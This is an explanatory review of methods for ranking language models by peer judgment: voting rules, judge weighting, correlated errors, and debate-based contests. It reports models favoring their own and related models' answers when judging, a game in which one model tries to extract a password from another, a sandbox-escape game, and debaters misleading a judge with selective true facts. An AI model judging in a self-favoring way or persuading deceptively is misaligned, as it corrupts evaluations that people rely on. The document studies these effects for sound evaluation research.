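independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. These questions had agreed labels, unlike stories, but Kohli found a similar figure of 2.0 effective votes when the panel chose the better of two responses. Like a rotation of judges, a voting rule can't correct an error that most of them share.

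### A test with six models

Gao and colleagues compared voting rules in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026. Their main pool contained three versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2024. Each model answered every question and then ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own, without ties or comments. The models judged creative writing on originality, structure and expressive quality.

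The human reference was Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same six models. Where possible, the researchers matched each benchmark to an arena category, such as mathematics for GSM8K and Chinese for CEval, a set of Chinese exam questions. For each question, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the combined ranking and the arena's, then averaged the correlations. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

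| Benchmark | Best single judge | Borda | Kemeny–Young | Instant-runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.695 | 0.569 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.656 | 0.662 | 0.707 | 0.050 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.600 | 0.565 | 0.621 | −0.015 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.596 | 0.086 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.557 | 0.559 | 0.592 | 0.110 |
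| Creative writing | 0.465 | 0.406 | 0.486 | −0.113 |
| CEval (Chinese examinations) | 0.376 | 0.321 | 0.365 | −0.083 |

Kemeny–Young beat the best single judge on six of the seven benchmarks, but never by more than about 0.05. Borda count did worse than the best judge on four. The best judge is a demanding baseline, because an organizer without human votes wouldn't know which judge that was. On creative writing, the six judges averaged only about 0.26, so combining their rankings was much better than picking a judge at random.

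The researchers also tested the rules on questions written by GPT-4, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. On GenOverall, a set of 50 general questions, the mean correlation was 0.367 for Kemeny–Young and 0.313 for the best single judge. An appendix table gives different GenOverall figures: 0.436 for Kemeny–Young, 0.371 for the best judge, and 0.452 for Dodgson's method, the highest. Dodgson's method ranks a model by how few swaps of neighboring places in the judges' lists would make it a Condorcet winner. The appendix reports standard deviations of about 0.43, so with 50 questions each mean has a standard error of about 0.06, roughly the size of Kemeny–Young's lead over the best judge. These averages don't establish which method is better, and a question-by-question comparison would be more precise.

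The benchmark figures contain another sign of how small the differences are. Gao and colleagues list "Kendall aggregation" as a separate rule but acknowledge that it is equivalent to Kemeny–Young when all the rankings are complete. On creative writing the two score 0.449 and 0.486, a wider gap than the one between Kemeny–Young and the best judge. They attribute the gap to rankings that may be incomplete, which Kendall aggregation discards entirely and Kemeny–Young uses in part. But in their illustration, the extra incomplete ranking turns a 3–2 majority into a 3–3 tie, so the result they give for Kemeny–Young is one of two equally good orders. Some of the gap in the real data may likewise come from how the program breaks ties.

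The per-question figures measure agreement with the arena's order, but arena voters never saw these answers. If Claude 3 Haiku's successor, usually near the bottom, happens to write the best of six stories, a judge that ranks it first will score worse than one that follows the arena's order. A judge that repeated that order every time would score a perfect 1.0 without reading the answers. Some of the low figures for creative writing may therefore reflect real variation between stories rather than poor judgment.

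### Why instant-runoff did so badly

Ties probably explain part of instant-runoff's result. They strongly affect rank aggregation by elimination when there are few voters, and here there are only six judges. If four judges put one model first and two put another first, the other four models have no first places. Removing one of them transfers no votes, so the tie-breaking rule decides all four of the lowest places. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) found that this kind of elimination produced more rounds with ties than two related methods based on first places.

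The tie-breaking rule can change the winner, as *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) found in 9.2% of a collection of real-world voting records. *The vote Package* (2021), which documents election software, notes that an early version always eliminated the first-named candidate in a tie. If the strongest models were listed first, such a rule would push them down the ranking. Gao and colleagues give no rule for ties in their description of instant-runoff.

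Ties like these are not enough to explain averages near zero. If the first two places in the example with four tied models match the arena's order, breaking the ties at random would give an average correlation of 0.71, and even completely reversing the four tied models would give a correlation of 0.43. Yet on at least one MMLU question, instant-runoff exactly reversed the arena's order, while Kemeny–Young's correlation never fell below 0.029 on that benchmark.

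An error in the code or the tables probably contributed to these results. The one good result, an average of 0.569 on GSM8K, can't be right as printed, because the same table gives quartiles of 0.143, 0.429 and 0.543 and a maximum of 0.734, which limit the average to about 0.46. Instant-runoff does have weaknesses for small panels, but this experiment is poor evidence of how large they are.

### Results for whole benchmarks

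To get one ranking per benchmark, Gao and colleagues averaged each model's places in the Kemeny–Young rankings of the individual questions. Sorting by average place is Borda count, so their method combines judges with Kemeny–Young and questions with Borda count. They compared the result with the arena's order and with a ranking by accuracy, the share of questions a model answered correctly. Creative writing has no accuracy ranking because it has no answer key.

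| Benchmark | Pearson, accuracy | Pearson, Kemeny–Young | Kendall, accuracy | Kendall, Kemeny–Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEval | 0.227 | 0.714 | 0.138 | 0.467 |
| Creative writing | – | 0.914 | – | 0.867 |
| GSM8K | 0.319 | 0.941 | 0.086 | 0.867 |
| GPQA | 0.311 | 0.907 | 0.298 | 0.733 |
| MMLU | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.894 | 0.733 |

Kendall's coefficient, written τ, has a simple interpretation. Two rankings of n models agree on C pairs and disagree on D, and

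$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six models make only 15 pairs, so without ties each reversed pair lowers the coefficient by 2/15, or about 0.133. One reversed pair gives (14 − 1)/15 = 0.867, two give (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733, and four give (11 − 4)/15 = 0.467. The coefficients of 0.867 for creative writing and 0.733 for GPQA therefore differ by only one reversed pair, possibly two models with nearly equal arena scores.

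With so few models, chance can also produce fairly high values. Of the 720 possible orders, 20 have at most two pairs reversed, so a random order would reach 0.733 or better 2.8% of the time. The CEval result has four reversed pairs, and a random order would match or beat it almost 14% of the time.

For creative writing, the correlation with the arena's order rises from an average of 0.486 on individual questions to 0.914 when the questions are combined. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual stories, and the arena's order is itself an average over many prompts. The panel may therefore be useful for ranking models on creative writing even if it is unreliable on any one story.

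Gao and colleagues state that their method agrees with human preferences better than accuracy does on every benchmark, but their figures for MMLU contradict this. Accuracy has the higher correlation there, at 0.932 against 0.919 on Pearson's measure and 0.894 against 0.733 on Kendall's. The 0.894 is consistent with a version of Kendall's coefficient that adjusts for ties, if three of the fifteen pairs of models tied on accuracy and the other twelve were in the arena's order, since 12/√(15 × 12) = 0.894. The same calculation suggests that six pairs were tied on GSM8K. Accuracy may have done badly there partly because the problems were too easy to separate the models.

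### Votes for oneself

Gao and colleagues also tested whether voting reduces the effect of self-preference. For each model, they compared the average place it gave itself with the average place its peers gave it, then ran Kemeny–Young with and without the model's own vote. The differences between self-rankings and peer rankings were largest on IFEval, where the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave itself an average place of 1.84 and its peers gave it 2.76. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself 3.58 and its peers gave it 4.84.

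Removing the self-votes changed the Kemeny–Young results less. GPT-4o's average place moved from 1.76 to 2.18, and Haiku's from 5.36 to 5.30. The researchers conclude that the voting rule reduces the effect of self-preference. They also report that the rankings that included self-votes agreed best with the arena overall.

But any method that combines six judges reduces the influence of each one. In a plain average, GPT-4o's own vote would have a weight of one sixth, so removing that vote would move GPT-4o by 0.92/6, or about 0.15 places. Under Kemeny–Young, it moved by 0.42 places. Haiku, however, would move more under a plain average (0.21 places) than it did under Kemeny–Young (0.06). Across all six models on IFEval, the average movement was about 0.15 places under Kemeny–Young and would have been about 0.09 under a plain average. These results support using several judges, but they don't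 show that Kemeny–Young handles self-preference better than averaging does.

### Asking each judge for less

The number of answers to rank grows with the square of the number of models, so Gao and colleagues also tried a sparse design in which each judge ranks only three other models. They used an expander graph to assign models to judges. This is a network with few links but no poorly connected groups, so every model can still be compared with every other through intermediaries. They tested the design on a different pool of two Qwen and four DeepSeek models, using IFEval, CEval, MBPP and a writing benchmark. They describe the rankings as "largely consistent" with those from the full design, but present the comparison only as a plot.

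Having each judge rank three answers instead of five removes more information than it first appears to. When six judges each rank five answers, they supply 6 × 10 = 60 pairwise verdicts per question, or four for each of the 15 pairs. When they each rank three, they supply 6 × 3 = 18, or 1.2 per pair. A typical pair then depends on one judge, whose severity affects both answers equally but whose tastes may favor one of them. Using many questions can make up for this, particularly if the assignments change from one question to the next. With a hundred models and three answers per judge, however, there would be only 300 verdicts per question for 4,950 pairs, so a test with six models provides little evidence of how well the design would work at the scale where it saves the most judging.

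In all these experiments the judges had nothing to gain from the final ranking. Gao and colleagues leave strategic behavior, such as ranking a close rival last, to future work.

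## Estimating which judges to trust

Voting rules count every judge equally, although some judges are much better than others. Without an answer key, an organizer can't measure each judge's accuracy and weight its verdicts to match, and can only compare the judge's answers and verdicts with those of the other models. Researchers have found several ways to turn these comparisons into weights, all of which treat agreement with the other models as a sign of quality.

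### Giving more weight to the models that win

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, assume that better models are also better judges. A model's weight as a judge should then rise and fall with its score as a competitor. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Every model answers every question.
2. For each pair of answers to a question, five randomly chosen models decide which anonymous answer is better, or call a tie.
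3. Each judge s has a weight w(s) between 0 and 1, which starts at a random value. Model j's score is the total weight of the verdicts in its favor:

$$G_j = \sum_{\text{verdicts for } j} w_s$$

4. A computer adjusts the weights to make the correlation between weights and scores as high as possible.
5. The lowest-scoring model stops judging but stays in the ranking. The computer then repeats step 4, until about 60% of the judges are gone.

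If judges with weights of 0.9 and 0.2 prefer model A's answer and a judge with a weight of 0.6 prefers model B's, A gains 1.1 points and B gains 0.6. The researchers also tried Elo-style scores, in which beating a strong model counts for more.

To test whether better models are better judges, the researchers set the judges' weights by hand from a human ranking of the models. On data from Chatbot Arena, equal weights gave a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking. Weights that fell from 1 for the best model to 0 for the worst gave 0.82, and the reverse gave 0.72. Better models do seem to judge better, but giving them more weight added only 0.02 over equal weights. The full procedure reached 0.89, so most of its gain must come from something other than gradually favoring stronger models. It probably comes from removing the weak judges altogether, since the results improved as more of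 them were removed.

The pool consisted of fifteen models from 2023, of which GPT-3.5 was the strongest. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs each method ordered differently from the human ranking. A random order would reverse 52.5 pairs on average.

| Method | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, average of all fifteen | 34.9 | 38.8 | 33.1 |
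| PRD (weights from win rates) | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| PRE (weights from an exam with human labels) | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| PiCO | 14.5 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 as the only judge | 12 | 11 | 16 |

PiCO did far better than a judge picked at random and somewhat better than the two other weighting schemes, one of which used human labels. But GPT-3.5 judging alone did better than PiCO on all three datasets. An organizer who already knew which model was best could have used it as the only judge instead of running a peer review. PiCO would not always have identified that model, since its Elo-style rankings put GPT-3.5 first on Chatbot Arena but fifth on the other two datasets.

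### Finding the weakest of three

Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from the observation that an expert and a fairly knowledgeable person can both spot a beginner. They take three models at a time and have each judge the other two. The model that both others rate lower is the weakest.

In most of this scheme's experiments, a program determined each judge's vote by measuring which of the other two models gave answers closer to the judge's own, so the judge didn't have to read and compare answers. Suppose that A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, B answers 80 and C answers 60. A is wrong on at most ten of the questions B gets right, so A and B match on at least 70. If no two models give the same wrong answer, C can match either of them on at most 60. A and B are therefore closer to each other than either is to C, so both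 vote against C.

In general, let the three accuracies be a(i) > a(j) > a(k), and let m be the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. The method is certain to pick out the weakest model if

$$a_k < a_i + a_j - 1 - m$$

If B and C gave the same wrong answer on 12 questions, they could agree on as many as 72, and the guarantee would fail. The method often works even when this condition is not met, because the condition assumes the least favorable overlap of correct answers.

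Dhurandhar and colleagues build a full ranking from such triplets in two ways. The first, greedy triplet ranking, starts with any three models, removes the weakest and adds the next model, until every model has been included and two remain. These two take the top places in random order. The procedure then repeats with the removed models, using the top-ranked model to order each later pair.

Full triplet ranking uses every triplet and gives each model a reputation r, which starts at 1. Let y(ijk) be 1 if judge k prefers model i to model j, and 0 otherwise. With n models, the weighted support for i over j is

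$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k y_{ijk}\, r_k$$

Model i beats model j if m(ij) is at least as large as m(ji). Model i's new reputation is the share of the other models it beats, which becomes its weight as a judge in the next pass. The passes continue until the reputations settle. Forty models make 9,880 triplets, so the greedy version is much cheaper when each comparison costs money.

The main test used news summaries by 40 models. The researchers measured success with rank-biased overlap, which compares the tops of two rankings at increasing depths and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. On 3,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, full triplet ranking scored 0.889 and the greedy version 0.885. A baseline that compared each summary with the most common two-word phrases in all the models' summaries scored 0.805.

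The "true" ranking in this test, however, came from ROUGE scores, which here counted two-word phrases shared with reference summaries. The triplet judges used the same measure to compare summaries with their own. The result shows that triplets can approximate a ROUGE ranking without the references, but not that they can find the model that writes the best summaries. The only comparison with human preferences was small. Three annotators picked the best responses from four versions of a chatbot on 100 prompts, and full triplet ranking placed the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two.

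In simulated multiple-choice tests with few possible answers, the triplet methods and the most-common-answer baseline all did very badly. On a yes-or-no question, all the models that are wrong give the same answer, so weak models vote for one another. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore recommend the triplet methods for long texts, where there are many different ways to be wrong.

### Measuring how sharply a judge distinguishes

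A strict judge does little harm in pairwise comparisons, because its strictness affects both answers. A judge that can hardly tell the answers apart is a bigger problem. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, add a number for this to the Bradley–Terry model. If models i and j have scores s(i) and s(j), the probability that judge k prefers i is

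$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{judge } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

The discrimination parameter γ(k) measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference in quality. If i leads j by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers i 88% of the time, a judge with γ = 1 does so 73% of the time, and one with γ = 0.05 does so 51% of the time. Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

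The method chooses the scores and γ values that together make the recorded verdicts most probable. A judge gets a high γ if its verdicts consistently follow the order that emerges from all the verdicts, and a γ near zero if they look random relative to that order. Each verdict affects the scores in proportion to its judge's γ. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how sharply a judge discriminates relative to the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is objectively correct.

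It isn't obvious that the data can determine both sets of numbers at once. The paper's identifiability theorem describes exactly how much they leave open. As long as at least two models differ in quality, two sets of parameters predict the same probabilities for every pair and judge only if

$$\tilde{s} = a s + b, \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = \gamma / a$$

for some constants b and a, where a is not zero. Doubling every score and halving every γ, for example, changes no prediction. Xu and colleagues remove this freedom by making the scores add up to zero and the γ values multiply to one.

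The constant a can also be negative. Reversing the ranking and giving every judge a negative γ would fit the verdicts equally well, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether the judges are good or all prefer the worse answer. The researchers rule out the second possibility by assuming that every γ is positive, which is reasonable for most tasks.

The added parameter matters most for confidence intervals, the ranges that should contain a model's true score 95% of the time. Xu and colleagues simulated verdicts from judges of unequal sharpness, with 500 datasets for each setting, and fitted both the judge-aware model and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The judge-aware intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The ordinary intervals did so less often, and the shortfall grew as verdicts were added, because the intervals narrowed while the bias from treating all judges alike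 remained.

The evidence from real judges is weaker. On a dataset of 45 models, 18 judges and about 36,000 comparisons, the average interval was 0.185 wide in the judge-aware ranking and 0.211 wide in the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues read this as greater precision, but the two rankings put scores on different scales. The best and worst models were 1.84 apart in the judge-aware ranking and 2.21 apart in the ordinary one. Relative to that distance, the judge-aware intervals were slightly wider on average, at 10.1% compared with 9.5%. On Chatbot Arena data, they were about 20% compared with 14%.

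The rankings did improve on Chatbot Arena. With ten model judges and 20 competitors, the rank correlation with human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996, about the same as if three pairs of neighboring models were swapped in the human ranking. The paper also highlights GPT-4's move from third place to first, but GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003, and the interval for its score was 0.515 to 0.941.

In another test, the researchers used six weaker judges and two they had identified beforehand as strong. The strong pair received the highest γ values, 3.51 and 2.91, while one weak judge received 0.046. The judge-aware model's rank correlation with a reference ranking was 0.921, compared with 0.832 for the ordinary model. However, the reference was the judge-aware model's own fit to the full dataset, which gave that model an advantage.

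Spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges could make the ranking less accurate, because each judge then supplied too little data. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing the number of judges in proportion to the number of comparisons.

### When judges share their mistakes

Agreement is good evidence of quality if judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose that five judges each pick the better of two stories 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

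$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.837$$

If three of the five judges always agree with one another, they decide every vote and the other two have no effect. The majority is then right only as often as those three are, which is 70% of the time.

Real models fall between these cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

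| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. On HuggingFace, a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An organizer therefore cannot assume that a panel of the best models from several companies will be independent.

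Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, much as a triplet judge does in a multiple-choice test. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it made the same mistake itself, and marks a correct answer as wrong wherever its own answer is wrong. Suppose that a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that 60% of the errors it shares with another model involve the same wrong answer:

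| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Both correct | 55 | 77 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 9 | 4.2 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64 | 81.2 |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by almost 9, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to about 17. If the weaker model came from the judge's own provider and shared 90% of its wrong answers in such cases, it would score 68.5. Kim and colleagues also found, on both leaderboards, that judges systematically inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own provider or with their own architecture. Leaving out self-scores, the usual remedy for self-preference, does not correct this bias toward related models.

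### How agreement can reward the largest family

In the example with five judges, each is right 70% of the time, but they don't look equally accurate to someone without the answers. The three that always agree with one another match the majority every time. Each of the other two matches it only when that judge and the majority are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A method that weights judges by agreement will therefore give the three more weight, although they already decide every vote. It would do the same if the three were right only 60% of the time and the other two 80%. The more accurate judges would then match the majority 56% of the time and lose influence to the less accurate ones.

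PiCO's weights can lock in such an advantage. Suppose that three of five models belong to one family and the other two resemble each other. The three models outside a pair judge it. Every judge prefers answers from its own group and is evenly split when both answers come from the same group. If the family's judges each have weight w and the outsiders each have weight v, PiCO's formula gives these scores, per question:

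$$G_{\text{family}} = 5w + 2v, \qquad G_{\text{outsider}} = 1.5w + 3v$$

With w = 1 and v = 0.1, the family scores 5.2 and the outsiders 1.8. With the weights reversed, the family scores 2.5 and the outsiders 3.15. In both cases the models with the higher weights have the higher scores, so the correlation that PiCO maximizes is 1. Neither solution depends on the quality of the answers. But the family scores higher unless an outsider's weight is more than 3.5 times a family member's, so most starting points favor the larger group. The elimination step then removes the outsiders from the panel first.

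The published results are compatible with this problem but don't establish it. In PiCO's Elo-style rankings, the same five judges survived elimination on all three datasets: GPT-3.5 and four models built on Meta's LLaMA (WizardLM, Guanaco and two sizes of Vicuna). GPT-3.5 came fifth, behind the other four, on two of the datasets. But these five were also the highest-ranked members of PiCO's pool in Xu and colleagues' Chatbot Arena ranking, which closely followed human votes, so the elimination step probably kept the right judges, even if their final order was wrong.

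The judge-aware model has a similar weakness, because it assumes that judges err independently once their sharpness is taken into account. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases among similar judges to future work. In their mixed panel, the two judges with the highest γ both came from Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. These judges may have been the best, as the researchers had expected, and a Qwen model was close behind with a γ of 2.84. But the γ values alone can't distinguish a judge's skill from its similarity to related judges.

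Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonerRank*, make this objection to both PiCO and triplet ranking, arguing that models with shared biases can outvote a better one and that the weights then amplify the mistake. Their alternative begins with each model's reasoning. Every response must contain an answer, several reasoning steps, supporting evidence and a conclusion, and loses a point for each missing part. A program also measures how similar in meaning each step is to the next one and to the closest piece of evidence. The K models with the best totals then vote on each question, and their most common answer serves as the reference:

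$$A_{\text{consensus}} = \arg\max_A \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}(A_i = A)$$

The final ranking depends on how often each model agrees with this consensus. Zhang and colleagues report that the method outperformed majority voting, triplet ranking and peer review on three sets of questions with known answers. However, similarity between steps measures whether an argument stays on topic, which a false argument can also do. If most of the top K models come from one family, their shared errors count as correct answers. The consensus step also needs answers that can match exactly, so it would not work for six short stories.

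Organizers can limit these effects by allowing only one judge per family. In the five-judge example, counting the three identical judges as one vote raises the majority's accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. But Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that this rule would remove only a small part of the correlation among real models, because most of the agreement on wrong answers remains even when the models come from different companies.

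### What a small labeled sample can correct

Without labels, an organizer can see that three judges always agree but can't tell whether they are excellent or make the same mistakes. A sample of human verdicts can help distinguish these possibilities. In the earlier case, the three identical judges are right 60% of the time and the other two 80%. On 100 labeled pairs, the organizer would expect about 60 correct verdicts from each of the three and 80 from each of the other two, with a chance error of about 6 points in the difference. The best policy is to follow the two better judges when they agree and the group of three when they disagree. If the two better judges err independently, this gives the right answer 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 83.2% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple majority.

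The gain is large because a bad group controlled the vote. Better weights help little when nearly all judges make the same mistakes. Kohli, whose nine judges were worth about two independent votes, also tried weighting them by accuracy and with a standard method for estimating annotators' error rates. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Across four datasets, reweighting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when it could use all the correct answers. On the main dataset, 11% of the gap would be about 2.4 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of its 1,000 questions, and no set of weights can recover a correct answer that no judge gave. Methods that model the correlations directly may do better, and Kohli cites one called CARE that cut aggregation error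 by up to 25%.

Labels can also correct the models' scores without changing the judges' weights. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the error separately for each combination of judge and model, because a judge may overrate one model and underrate another. Suppose a judge prefers model A to model B in 60% of 2,000 comparisons. On another 200 comparisons that people have also judged, the judge prefers A in 61% and the people prefer A in 54%. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 53%. This removes the judge's average bias, including any favoritism toward its own family, if the labeled comparisons are a random sample drawn from the same kind of prompts.

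The size of the labeled sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the comparisons, the corrected win rate has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 3.5, so the 2,000 model verdicts add no precision. If they disagree on only a tenth, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, about what 420 human verdicts alone would give. Kohli cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. In peer evaluation, that limit applies to every judge when it marks the best model in the pool.

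## Ranking models through debates and contests

In a contest, two models answer a question, criticize each other's answers and reply to the criticism, and then judges pick a winner. The models point out flaws that judges in the schemes described so far have to find themselves. The results go into a rating system, usually Elo or Bradley–Terry, as votes do in an arena.

### One match from start to finish

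*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs a tournament of this kind without people. A language model acting as examiner writes the questions. In one match, the question was how many ways the letters of LETTER can be arranged. The right answer is 6!/(2! × 2!) = 180, because E and T each occur twice. Yi-34B-Chat miscounted the repeated letters and got the factorials wrong. Its opponent, Claude 3 Haiku, pointed out both errors and asked the same question about BANANA. The answer is 6!/(3! × 2!) = 60, but Yi got the factorials wrong again.

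In the first round, one model answers, the other criticizes the answer and asks a follow-up question, and the first replies. The models swap roles in the second round. In the third, each criticizes the other and asks one more question. Both models see the whole exchange, and each can write private notes. The program cuts off turns that are too long because model judges tend to favor longer responses.

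The five highest-ranked models from outside both contestants' families then read and judge the match. Each gives a verdict with reasons, reads the other judges' verdicts and may change its own, and the majority decides. Auto-Arena still relies on reference answers in two places. It uses scores on MMLU, which has an answer key, to set the first committee and pairings, and the best judge writes a reference answer for questions on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

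In the main test, each of nine models met four opponents of similar rating, which covered 18 of the 36 possible pairs. Each pair had 40 battles. The final ranking had a rank correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation was 0.867 when the committee judged only the opening answers, and 0.883 when it judged the battles without discussing them. With nine models, swapping two neighbors in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by about 0.017, so the battles improved the ranking by the equivalent of three swaps and the discussion by two. These differences are too small to establish that either helps. With 15 models the correlation was 0.921, but Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without battles at that size.

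### Judges who confer

Discussion among judges goes back at least to *PRD* (Peer Rank and Discussion), by Li, Patel and Du (2023). Peer Rank weights each judge by its own win rate as a contestant. In Peer Discussion, two judges each give a verdict with reasons, then take turns responding to each other, for up to four turns in all. Li and colleagues tested Peer Discussion on 140 long-answer questions, for which experts had already chosen the better of two answers. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the experts.

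| Judges | First alone | Second alone | After discussion, first opens | After discussion, second opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Claude | 72.9% | 67.1% | 74.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4, GPT-3.5 | 72.9% | 57.9% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4, more random GPT-4 | 72.9% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Claude, more random Claude | 66.4% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 67.1% |

One question is worth 0.7 points, so GPT-4 got at most two more questions right after a discussion with Claude. It did better after a discussion with a copy of itself, so the benefit can't come only from exposure to a different model's view. The two copies of Claude did worse together than the better copy did alone.

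Discussion reduced some biases. GPT-3.5 initially preferred answers by its relative GPT-3 to human answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 58.7% for human annotators, and discussion brought this down to 62.2%. But the order of speaking mattered, because the judge that spoke first rarely changed its preference. GPT-4 kept its preference in 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76, which is useful if the judge that changes least is also the better one.

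A persuasive judge can also win the others over to a wrong verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that debate made the verdicts of one multi-judge system less robust, and suggests that confident but false arguments and early claims that anchored the discussion partly caused this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that in panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted the correct one. In diverse panels, the effect was reversed. Two random members of Auto-Arena's committee gave the same verdict 53% of the time before discussion and 64% after, but greater agreement alone doesn't show that the verdicts improved.

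### Letting the rules decide

Some contests need no judge. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 7,000 simulations of seven games with 13 models and computed Bradley–Terry ratings from the results. Chess, poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice have rules that determine the winner. In Gandalf, also among the seven, one model tries to make another reveal a password.

MathQuiz shows how a program can referee a contest in which the models write the questions:

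1. The program picks a random whole number up to 1,000, in one match 439, and asks the "teacher" model for a question with that answer.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7.
3. The program hides the number and makes the teacher solve its own question. If it fails, the "student" model wins.
4. The student, here Llama 3.1 405B, tries to answer. It failed after several attempts, so Claude won.

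This check catches most bad questions, but a teacher that makes the same mistake when writing a question and when solving it will still pass, and a student that reasons correctly will then lose.

Students gave wrong answers in fewer than 10% of games, because few teachers could write a question that was both valid and hard. In PyJail, a model must build a restricted programming environment and then break out of it. Models escaped their own designs less than 2% of the time. The seventh game, Debate, did need judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it, although the contestants included GPT-4o itself and a newer Claude, which excelled at the game.

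Newer contests use similar checks. In *The Token Games* (2026), two models set each other puzzles, and a model loses the round if its own solution fails. In *MathDuels* (2026), 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems each, and a verifier based on GPT-5.4 rejected only 11 of the 570. A model's rating depends on both the problems it writes and those it solves.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) turned question-answering benchmarks into debates among eleven models, with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o also competed, but it ranked below DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) tested four models in debates against critics from several families and warns that a debate may not put enough pressure on a model to measure it accurately.

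### Does the true claim win?

Because a debate rewards whoever persuades the judge, a debate ranking measures truthfulness only if true claims are easier to defend before that judge.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, not to rank them. They based it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below one million. She must then give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and if these add up to her total, at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, and Alice splits that half again. After about 20 halvings they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without counting all the primes. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE,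 the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes extremely long.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simplified debate in which debaters take turns revealing true facts, and the judge can take in only N facts from each side. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal them all and the judge will reach the truth. In a shorter debate, selective use of facts can mislead the judge. Suppose a plan has ten equally important effects, two good and eight bad, and the judge assumes each unknown effect is equally likely to be good or bad. If each side reveals two effects, one side will name the two good ones and the other will name two bad ones. The judge will then estimate that (2 + 6 × 0.5)/10, or 50%, of the effects are good, when the true figure is 20%,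 even though both sides revealed only true facts.

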